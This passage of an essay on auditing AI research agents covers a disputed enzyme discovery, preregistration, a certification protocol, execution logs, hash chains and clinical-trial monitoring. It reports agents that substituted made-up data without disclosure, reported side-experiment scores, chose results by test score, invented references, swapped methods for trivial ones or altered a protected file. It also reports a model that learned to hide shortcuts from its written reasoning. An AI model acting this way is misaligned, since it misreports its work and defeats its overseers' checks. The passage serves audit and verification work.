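The full text of the brief would help considerably to settle this. "Find new reverse transcriptase systems" leaves nearly everything to the agents, but a brief that mentioned repeats, or the unusually large "jumbo" phages where ART occurs, would have revealed much of the answer. An auditor would also want the agents' standing instructions, which can contain hints just as the prompt can, and records of the searches that Anthropic ran before this one. If the team tried several briefs and adjusted them after seeing the results, its scientists steered the work between runs even though none of them intervened in the final one. Someone also chose ART from among 19 reports, and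 notes on that choice would show how much human judgement went into it.

The Copenhagen team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reported that the team had shared its research with the model. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions. Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

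Anthropic denies that the idea travelled through training data or through staff access to the Copenhagen conversations, and each route would leave different records. To check the first, an auditor would need the inventory of data used to train Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, and could look in it for the team's sequences or for "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. To check the second, the auditor would need the log of who opened the conversations. The denial may well be true, but Anthropic holds all these records, and the public has only its word unless it lets an outsider examine them.

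The search transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem about whether Claude learned from Mestre's conversations where to look. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite them in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* to show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and link this behaviour to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. Both findings suggest that the model can recognise such patterns itself. But a model that had learned from those conversations to look beside these enzymes might have written the same words on finding the repeats, and its signals would have responded the same way.

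Anthropic could run a more telling test by giving the same brief to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model also found ART, the conversations were not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be hard to interpret, because older models are usually weaker.

Anthropic said that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre's team has not published its findings, so the company's statement and Mestre's can both be accurate. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, but said of the repeats that "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", according to Bot Mutiny, quoting the New York Times. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports that Mestre described the system itself in 2022. Since Anthropic claims only the repeats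 and their arrangement as new, a 2022 file that mentions only the enzyme would not establish priority over the company.

Dated notebooks, drafts and the history of the team's code could show when Mestre noticed the repeats. Anthropic may hold the best evidence, because its servers recorded when the team sent each message and Mestre could not have altered those times. Even a clear date might not settle who deserves credit, because scientists usually credit whoever publishes first and Mestre may not have been the only one who knew. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

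### How a protocol removes hidden choices

In the Cashmeran example, the provenance record shows that the agent dropped a reading of 60, but not whether it had a rule for dropping wells before it saw that reading. If the rule came first, the exclusion is routine. If the agent calculated both answers and then found a reason to prefer 4%, the result reflects the agent's preferences more than Cashmeran's properties.

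In PROV, the link between an agent and an activity can name a plan, an entity that describes the steps the agent meant to follow. If the plan has a trustworthy date and says "exclude wells with visible bubbles in the plate photograph", the auditor can check the exclusions against the photograph.

Choices like this can greatly increase the rate of false positives when they are combined. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. They let an imaginary researcher choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice is defensible by itself. With all four available, 61% of the simulated experiments produced a "significant" result, instead of the 5% expected at the significance threshold used. A reader who sees only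 the final analysis cannot tell that there were others.

Preregistration deals with this by having researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public registry, which dates the entry, before they see the data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. With Registered Reports, a journal also reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. The promise removes a second hidden choice, in which authors and editors leave a disappointing study unpublished.

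To test how much difference this makes, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The first figure is oddly high. A study of a false hypothesis should rarely come out positive, and a study of a true one does so only as often as its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size) allows. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, the studies would have needed 96% power to produce that many successes honestly, and few psychology studies come close. The 44% is easier to explain, because studies with 90% power would produce it if a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

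The gap may reflect the kinds of question researchers choose for Registered Reports as well as the effect of preregistration. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications of earlier work, often of findings that people already doubted. Scheel and colleagues found that replications supported the first hypothesis 39% of the time and original studies 50%, so even the original studies were far below the 96% for ordinary papers. Researchers might also pick Registered Reports for their riskier ideas, which would lower the success rate even if the ordinary papers were unbiased. That preference probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to be very strong to explain most of it.

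### A preregistration claim that failed

An auditor who finds the word "preregistered" in a paper still has to open the registration. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories tried to replicate 16 of their own new discoveries and succeeded 86% of the time, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier large projects. The researchers credited careful methods, including large samples and preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered their analyses.

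Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared that statement with the project's documents and found it was wrong. The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. Early documents described a different project, on the tendency of effects to shrink when researchers repeat a study. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice also cited "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration, but disputed the journal's other concerns.

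The 86% may still be right despite the retraction, and the journal invited a new manuscript. The retraction shows that a registration covers particular claims, just as a GLP signature covers particular statements. Each experiment in the project could have passed an audit against its own plan, while the headline result, which combined them, had no plan. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could catch this because the project's files were open and dated. If the laboratories had kept only the final version of each document, the critics would have had little to compare.

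AI research systems make it harder to verify that a plan was registered before the analysis was run. A human team that registers a plan for a new drug trial cannot have seen the results, because the patients have not yet taken the drug. An agent that already has the dataset can find an analysis that works and then register it, and the registry's date would still be genuine. For such studies, registration is convincing only if someone else holds back the data, or the final scores, until the plan is fixed.

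### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bases an audit on that idea. Its Discovery Certification Protocol applies to AI agents whose results have a numerical score, such as a faster program or a more accurate prediction. Before the agent starts, the claimant registers the task, the model, the tools, the budget, the rules for a valid answer and the statistical analysis. An evaluator keeps the final test sealed until the agent has committed to its answer. The result must then pass up to three gates.

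Two of the trials used real data. In one, called Yacht, an agent studied a program that makes predictions from measurements of yacht hulls and their speed. The program has four settings, each on or off, which gives 16 combinations. The agent knew how well two combinations performed, could measure eight more, and had to predict the remaining six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table of 16 results showed the effect of switching each setting. The other, Ionosphere, used the same design with radar data.

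**Gate 1** tests whether the result is useful. The result must beat a registered baseline by a minimum margin, here 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline for Yacht filled all 14 unknown entries with the average of the two known ones and scored 0. The agent's table scored 0.7677 and passed.

This gate was not very demanding. The evaluator, not the agent, inserted the eight measured values into the table. Ning and colleagues calculated the scores with the other six entries left at the average instead of using the agent's predictions. Yacht would have scored 0.2986 and Ionosphere 0.4263, and both would still have passed. The agent's predictions did raise the scores substantially, by 0.4691 for Yacht and 0.2289 for Ionosphere.

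**Gate 2** tests whether the agent needed its research, or whether the same model could have reached the score by reasoning from what it knew at the start. Fresh copies of the model, called challengers, receive the same starting material, tools and budget, along with any web pages the original agent read, but not its notes or any new measurements. Challengers may use any valid method, and the claim fails if one of them comes within a small tolerance of the original score.

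The Yacht and Ionosphere trials each had 96 challengers, and none succeeded. The protocol uses a standard formula for zero successes in independent attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.0468, at 99% confidence, on the chance that a new challenger would succeed. The protocol required a bound of 0.05 or less, so both trials passed.

| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's score | 0.7677 | 0.6551 |
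| Score a challenger needed | 0.7177 | 0.6051 |
| Best of 96 challengers | 0.4641 | 0.4171 |
| Score with measured values but no predictions | 0.2986 | 0.4263 |
| Repeat runs with measurements that reached the level | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Repeat runs without measurements that reached it | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The Ionosphere column shows that Gate 2 mostly detected whether an agent had access to the data. Inserting eight measurements mechanically scored higher than the best of the 96 challengers, who had no measurements. The gate tests how well agents know the data, so those who could not see it were likely to do badly. The gate does establish that the result depended on new observations, which is useful to know when an agent might have recalled the answer from its training, but it does not establish that the agent was clever.

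The bound also applies only to the registered model and budget. Both trials used a DeepSeek model, and a stronger one might have found a route that all 96 challengers missed. To check that the set-up worked, Ning and colleagues ran 45 control sessions in each trial, and all succeeded. But the agents in those sessions only had to copy a marker from one file and submit it, so the controls didn't test whether an agent could find an answer.

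In a separate trial on a packing puzzle, Gate 2 caught a claim. The original agent scored 0.9349. A challenger with no feedback from earlier attempts produced two valid answers, the better of which scored 0.9363. The original agent's answer was good, but its experiments had not been necessary to reach it.

**Gate 3** is an optional test of whether feedback from experiments helps. The two agents in each pair start from the same saved point. One gets truthful measurements and the other gets a neutral message with no data. In a further set of pairs, working on problems with known answers, the agents get two different kinds of empty message, to check that the wording alone makes no difference.

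With truthful measurements, the agent reached the original Yacht score in 9 of 30 runs and the Ionosphere score in 16 of 30. It never reached either score without them. The feedback evidently mattered, but neither trial met the protocol's strict standard. For Yacht, the protocol required the lower end of the 99% interval for the difference in success rates to be at least 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.078 to 0.571. One Yacht agent had also altered a protected file during the comparison of empty messages, which left that check incomplete. Both trials therefore ended as "inconclusive" at Gate 3.

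The repeat rates may be the most useful numbers in the paper for someone who has to sign. An ordinary process audit examines only the run that produced the result. Even if the Yacht run had perfect records and an exemplary protocol, a second run of the same system would fall short about 70% of the time. That does not make the first answer wrong, because the sealed test had already scored it. Without a sealed test, a signatory who sees one successful run cannot tell whether it was typical.

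The protocol's own record includes a rule that changed late. In a third trial with real data, on images of dried beans, one challenger created an unexpected file in a reserved folder, which left the audit incomplete under the registered rules. Ning and colleagues amended the rule after seeing the Gate 2 scores, and the trial then passed. They report both decisions and when the rule changed, and they label the pass exploratory. An outsider can therefore dispute the amendment without having to discover it first, as Protzko's critics had to.

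Ning and colleagues issued no formal certificates. The protocol requires an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed test, verify the provenance and countersign the result, but none took part, and the researchers collected and replayed all the records themselves. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the model fees were $39.23 for the Yacht audit and $32.98 for Ionosphere, though an authority would also have to pay its staff.

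A version of Gate 2 could help with the enzyme dispute. Anthropic would give fresh agents the original brief and count how often they found the repeats. Someone would first have to define what counts as finding them, since ART has no numerical score. The test could show how readily the model reaches the result from public data, but not who saw the repeats first. The protocol marks historical priority as "not assessed" in every record it produces.

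## What execution logs reveal and whether they can be trusted

Ning and colleagues registered their rules and sealed the final test before the agents started. But most auditors arrive after the work is over and get a finished paper, perhaps the code, and sometimes the execution log. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the code and log help auditors.

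One study examined two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a task from a first plan to a written paper without human help. It checked them for four faults that make results seem better than they are: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the flattering measure, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report.

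### Four faults in an invented task

The training data of the models behind these systems might already include the answers to any existing task, so Luo and colleagues invented a new one. Each item is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI research system has to design a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

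To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers gave each one a list of 20 datasets under random five-letter names and asked it to choose four. Each dataset came with a supposed best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see those scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The order was random, so this didn't favour easy datasets, but list position is a poor reason for choosing a benchmark.

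To test for data leakage, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a method that learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that something was wrong. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded these limits in five of 20 runs, and scored 100% in three of those, after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and mentioned neither in its papers. According to the log of one of those runs, it did so to speed up training.

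To test whether the systems chose flattering measures, Luo and colleagues used two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in its instructions. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. These choices were arbitrary, but the researchers found no sign that either system was choosing measures for their higher scores.

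The most serious fault Luo and colleagues found was the use of test scores to choose what to report. Each system runs several experiments and then picks one to develop or report. Test scores should not influence that choice, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. After the reversal, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which now had the best test score, 49.0% of the time, up from zero.

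The reversal exaggerates the practical harm, because validation and test scores usually rise and fall together. But the fault is almost impossible to see in a paper that describes only the winning experiment, while the log also contains the experiments that lost.

### What an automated auditor caught

Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It judged each project twice, once from only the paper and once from the paper, log and code.

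| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with log and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, this auditor did about as well as chance, which would give 50%. With the log and code, it caught 78.3% of the faults but also raised many false alarms. If one project in ten had a fault, more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

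The experiment did not test the log and the code separately, so it doesn't show which helped more. The auditor's instructions also described the fault to look for, so the results don't cover faults that nobody anticipated.

The more important limit is that the 74% was measured on logs that matched what happened. Data leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them. When they changed a project's code to leak test data, they also edited the log to match. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The results support that, but a journal would still need some reason to believe the logs.

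### Papers that do not match their own code

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five AI research systems wrote about five problems in computer systems, such as how to cut the cost of moving data between clouds. They re-ran each system's code to see whether it produced the score in the paper. They also looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and compared each paper's description of its method with the code.

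| System | Scores verified | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

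The systems other than ScientistOne invented up to 21% of their references, and their scores could be verified in as few as 42% of papers. The described method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers. The score check excludes one of the five problems because that problem's score depends on hardware speed.

In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failed score checks, the writing stage had reported a score from a side experiment instead of from the code that the system submitted. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues traced the higher number to a side experiment recorded in a summary file that the system had kept. Without that file, they would have known only that the score did not reproduce.

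AutoResearchClaw's failures look more innocent. Five of its 15 programs crashed because helper files they needed were missing when the auditors ran them. Its methods and code matched poorly because the stage that wrote the papers had no information about how the program worked and made up a description from the experiment's metadata.

ScientistOne's near-perfect results need careful interpretation because Meng and colleagues built the system themselves. They designed it to keep the evidence that these checks look for, and one of its components tests every claim before it finishes a paper. The results show that developers can build a system to pass such an audit, but they are weaker evidence that ScientistOne is better than its rivals, which the researchers had to adapt to the tasks. The AI Scientist v2 is designed for machine-learning experiments, and Meng and colleagues attribute most of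 its rule-breaking to its mismatch with the tasks. They advise leaving it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on method and code.

Even ScientistOne got one description badly wrong. It reported a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

### Swapping the experiment for an easier one

Agents often depart from a method when they run out of memory or time. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with ABE-Ralph, a framework that turns a published paper into a list of requirements, such as the components a model must have and the minimum amount of data. It then guides an agent through reproducing the paper and compares the agent's code and results with the list.

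In 30 attempts across 12 areas of machine learning, 93% of runs executed successfully, but only 13 of the 30 passed every check. The other 17 often had several problems. Sixteen left out part of the required work, six quietly changed the data or training settings, and five replaced the central method with something trivial. One of those five was supposed to reproduce a system that looks up documents and writes an answer from them. The part that writes answers failed to compile, so the agent substituted a simple text lookup, which matched the expected scores without any training.

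Four runs followed the method but were too small to test it. In one, simple models beat the paper's proposed method, which would wrongly suggest that the paper's claim was false. Two others only saved correct results under the wrong names. ABE-Ralph's own checks determined which runs counted as clean, and most of the failures involved unfinished work, so these figures do not measure how often deception occurred.

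Rerunning the code does not always reveal that it uses a different method from the one reported. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited projects by AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI models. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those it did not match the method or settings in the report.

Someone therefore has to compare the paper with the code, and AI models are not yet thorough enough to do it alone. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches from users' complaints on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. Of the 22 models given the papers and code, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the mismatches. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

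The models had the most trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. A model can search the code for a step the paper describes, but it has to notice an omitted step among thousands of lines and judge that it matters.

When the models reported a mismatch, they were usually right. In a closer study of 20 papers with 129 known mismatches, 88% of GPT-5's reports were correct, but it found only 51% of the mismatches. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95% and 41%. Reports from such models are worth taking seriously, but the models miss so many mismatches that a lack of reports is only weak evidence that a paper has none.

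### How often an auditor gets the records

All of this assumes that the auditor has something to examine. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at what the developers of 24 research systems had published. They found code for 83% of the systems and prompts for 71%, but seeds or execution traces (logs) for only 38%. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and anyone who has it can often repeat a run exactly.

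The 38% overstates how many systems published logs, because releasing either seeds or traces was enough to count. ResearchAgent, one of the nine systems counted, released seeds but no traces. But a developer may keep logs and show them to an auditor without publishing them. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

Shen and colleagues started with 188 AutoSOTA projects and had to set aside 92, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In one project they kept, the supposed trained model was a web page saved under the wrong file name. They could run only the final evaluation, which gave an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. They recorded the result as blocked because the missing model might explain the difference.

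*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separates confirmed mismatches from insufficient records. The team audited three AI research systems, checking whether their claims agreed with the cited sources, the code and the experiments. The counts add up to 344 checks. The claim held up in 158, and the auditors confirmed a mismatch in 14. They could not settle the other 172 from the available records within the fixed effort they allowed themselves, so insufficient records were about twelve times as common as confirmed mismatches. For the team's own system, XCIENTIST, only 26 of 362 checks remained open, though the team had designed it to keep such records.

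A signatory should ask how many claims the auditor could not settle, because a report of 14 errors is less reassuring if half the checks were inconclusive.

Even a full log can be hard to use. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a 2026 paper on auditing research agents, describes a strange result that The AI Scientist produced when it was meant to save energy. Independent evaluators spent hours tracing the result through code and logs to find out what the agent had really optimised, which took almost as much effort as the original research.

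### Whether the log is complete and unaltered

Drug regulators sum up what they expect of a record in the acronym ALCOA. It covers much the same ground as the GLP rules on raw data, and it works for an agent's log as well. Suppose an AI research system tests Cashmeran on cells:

| Requirement | What it means for the agent's log |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Each entry identifies the agent, the exact model version and the person it was working for |
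| Legible | An auditor can still read and understand the entry years later |
| Contemporaneous | The software records each step as it happens, and the agent does not reconstruct it afterwards |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the plate reader's first output, or a verified copy, and not only the agent's summary |
| Accurate | The entry agrees with what happened |

An extended version, ALCOA+, also requires records to be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness is hard to judge from the log alone, since an experiment that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The auditor needs an independent count. The model vendor's bill lists how many times the agent called the model, the computing centre keeps its own list of jobs, and the plate reader may store a record of every plate it has read. If the bill shows 5,000 calls and the log contains 4,600, the laboratory has to explain the other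 400.

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out, by mistake or deliberately. It is safer for separate software, placed between the agent and its tools, to copy every command and response to storage that the agent has no permission to change. This precaution is reasonable because one of the agents in Ning and colleagues' Yacht trial altered a protected file.

A hash chain can then reveal later changes. The logging software computes a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

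*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)*

Here H is a public formula that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. Suppose entry 40 records that the agent dropped a reading of 60, and someone later deletes that statement. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

Someone who controls the whole log could get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 40 onwards. The laboratory therefore regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps a regulator or a public time-stamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the experiment from those few dozen characters. But if the laboratory rewrites an entry that an earlier hash covered, the recomputed hash will not match the outsider's copy.

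A hash protects log entries only once the laboratory has sent it to an outsider. If the laboratory sends one every night, someone can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon. An outside time stamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but the event it describes could have happened much earlier or not at all. The laboratory could also run the experiment ten times, keep a valid hash chain for each run and show the auditor only the best run. To prevent that, the outsider has to register each run before it starts.

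A hash cannot show that an entry was true. If Surgisphere had hashed its patient database, the auditors still would not have known whether the patients existed. Similarly, a digital signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether the record is right. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which can properly sign the record of an action that broke the rules. It recommends stating which claim each hash or signature supports and what the auditor has to take on trust.

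### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many logs include text in which the model reasons about what to do next. This text can be very useful. Luo and colleagues used it to learn why Agent Laboratory had made up a dataset. But a model can do one thing and write another, or leave out the part that matters.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training had partly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts. Google cited this as a reason it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

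An auditor who searched the logs for admissions would have thought the model had improved a great deal. An admission is still good evidence that a model took a shortcut, because a model is unlikely to make one up. A log with no admission is much weaker evidence that it didn't, and how much weaker depends on the model's training. The auditor should therefore ask the vendor whether it ever penalised or rewarded the reasoning text, though the vendor may not know, because this can happen by accident, as it did at Google.

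Sometimes the log contains no readable reasoning. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, the company's interface returns an encrypted version of the model's internal reasoning and, optionally, a summary. Even a laboratory that saves everything it receives therefore lacks the legible original that the ALCOA standard requires, though it may have a summary.

Commands, file changes and tool outputs are a better basis for an audit than the agent's own explanations, provided the agent did not write those records itself. The auditor can also test an explanation. Suppose the agent wrote that it dropped a reading of 60 because there was an air bubble in the well. The auditor could give the same model the same readings with a photograph that shows no bubble. If it still drops the 60, the bubble was probably not the reason. The test takes only a few repeated runs, but it requires access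 to the same version of the model.

### When the auditor is wrong

Automated auditors raise false alarms and miss real faults. Shen and colleagues adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor to look for mismatches between reports and code in the 96 AutoSOTA projects they could examine. It found all 28 projects that had one, but its accuracy was only 31%, which means it flagged 94 of the 96. Flagging nearly every project doesn't help people decide where to look. Shen and colleagues' tool, ReAgent, did better, but its results work out to 39 flagged projects, of which 23 had a real mismatch, and it missed the other five. The comparison is a little unfair, because Luo and colleagues designed their method for other faults and Shen and colleagues were testing it against their own.

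A vote among several automated judges can still miss code that breaks the rules. Meng and colleagues had five judges look for such code. One DeepScientist program raised its score by moving values between the columns of a table, which destroyed the table's meaning. Only two of the five judges objected, so the program passed. An AI-Researcher program that used a similar trick was flagged.

An auditor's mistaken beliefs about the world can also cause false alarms. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI agents, published audits of the submitted code by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 concerned BadScientist, a system that writes fake papers to see whether AI reviewers will accept them. The auditor rated the submission high risk. One of its two most serious objections was that the code called for models named "gpt-5",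 "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", which it wrongly said did not exist.

The models did exist. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced GPT-5's release on August 7, about two months before the audit, which is dated October 14, 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* gives the exact name that programmers had to use, "gpt-5". The auditor also thought that "o3" did not fit OpenAI's naming, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) refers to the company's earlier "o-series". OpenAI had released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 that April.

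In October, the auditor wrote in its report that the names did not exist "as of January 2025". Judging by that date, it probably went wrong by relying on what it had learned in training without looking anything up. It also suggested asking the researchers whether the names were typing errors.

The auditor's other serious objection still deserved an answer. The submission included no experimental results, only a link to an anonymous website whose contents could change or disappear. Someone who dismissed the whole report because of the model names would have missed this. The auditor gave a file and line number for most of its objections, so a person could open the file, see that the code did call "gpt-5", and find OpenAI's announcement in a minute or two.

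## How much of the record to check

An AI research system can leave a log of 10,000 steps, and the person who has to sign off on its result may have time to read only a few hundred. The companies and universities that sponsor clinical trials have long faced the same problem. A large trial collects data on thousands of patients at more than a hundred hospitals, and many sponsors used to pay people to check all of it against the patients' files. Researchers have since run experiments on whether so much checking is worthwhile.

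### How monitors check a clinical trial

Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure drug on 2,000 patients at 100 hospitals. A nurse takes a reading and writes it in the patient's file, which is the source record. Someone then copies the number into a case report form, which goes to the company's database. The statisticians who analyse the trial see only the database.

The sponsor must make sure the database can be trusted. The rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the EU edition of a standard that drug regulators and companies agree on through the ICH, an international council. The sponsor first works out what could harm patients or distort the result, and bases a monitoring plan on those risks. It then appoints monitors, who must not be involved in running the trial at the hospital they check.

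On a site visit, a monitor checks that patients consented before they joined and met the entry criteria, that the pharmacy stored the drug properly and gave it to the right people, and that staff reported adverse events (any medical problems during the trial) on time. In source data verification, the monitor compares the case report forms with the patients' files. In source data review, the monitor reads the files to see whether staff followed the protocol, which can reveal problems that the forms don't cover.

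In central monitoring, statisticians and data managers compare the hospitals with one another without visiting them. They look for missing values, outliers, trends and data that vary too little. If the blood pressures from one hospital hardly differ between patients, someone may have made them up, even though each reading looks normal in its own file. Central monitors can't see anything that never reached the database, such as an unsigned consent form.

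Monitors report what they find, and the hospital corrects its errors, dating each correction and explaining it if necessary. Bigger problems go to the sponsor. If a problem could significantly affect patients or the reliability of the results, the sponsor has to look for the root cause and fix it. The sponsor also notifies the regulator or the ethics committee of serious cases, as local law requires, and considers dropping a hospital that does not improve.

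The ICH finalised this version of the guideline in January 2025. In the EU, its principles and main annex have applied since July 23, 2025, to trials of medicines that sponsors intend to submit to regulators. A second annex, which covers matters such as remote data collection and the use of data from ordinary medical care, takes effect on January 15, 2027.

The older guideline said that "in general there is a need for on-site monitoring". Under the new one, sponsors can monitor on site, remotely or centrally, and in some trials central monitoring alone may be enough. Monitors may verify a sample of the data, concentrating on what matters most to safety and the main result, and should adjust the sample if they find problems. Sponsors should also set acceptable ranges in advance where relevant. For example, a sponsor might decide that no more than 5% of patients may lack a final blood-pressure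 reading, and look for a systematic cause if more do.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much of the record anyone checked. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* examined 386 published trial protocols that mentioned monitoring. Only 8% fully specified what monitors would check, how often and who would do it.

### What full verification finds

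On-site monitoring devoted mainly to source data verification can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues used records from 1,168 completed studies by 53 sponsors to measure how much of the data changed as a result of verification. They attributed a correction to verification if it followed a monitor's query or came soon after a verification visit.

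Hospitals changed 3.7% of the data after first entering it. Automatic checks in the software prompted changes to 1.4% of the data, source data verification to 1.1%, and other reviews to 1.2%. In cancer trials, source data verification prompted changes to a higher share of the data, 2.7%.

Sheetz and colleagues concluded that verification has a negligible effect on data quality. They worked mostly for drug companies, which would save money by doing less verification, and they could not separate important data from trivial data. A correction rate of 1.1% could matter a great deal if the corrections were to the main outcome. The rate also covers only the errors that monitors caught.

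Software can detect a missing blood pressure because it leaves a blank on the form, but an adverse event that nobody enters leaves no blank. In the typical study, hospitals entered 11.8% of adverse events within a week after monitors had verified the data for the relevant visit. For serious events, such as those that put a patient in hospital, the figure was 3.6%. Hospitals would have entered some of these events anyway, so the percentages are upper estimates of what monitors found. To find missing events, a monitor has to start from the patient's file and check it against the database, because tracing database entries back to the file only covers events that someone entered.

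Eight drug companies classified 1,376 major or critical findings from their internal audits. About 11% related to source data verification, while 39% were problems that source data review should have caught, such as inadequate records of consent. Another 28% came from poor supervision by the doctor in charge.

### Experiments on checking less

For Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), Katharina Klatte and colleagues looked for studies that directly compared ways of monitoring, and only eight qualified. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues ran the largest test of lighter checking, ADAMON, inside 11 non-commercial trials and reported it in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017). They randomly assigned 213 trial sites to extensive or lighter monitoring. Monitors verified all the data for every patient at the extensive-monitoring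 sites. At the others, they generally checked that every patient existed and had consented, then verified key data for at least 20% or 50% of patients, depending on the risk.

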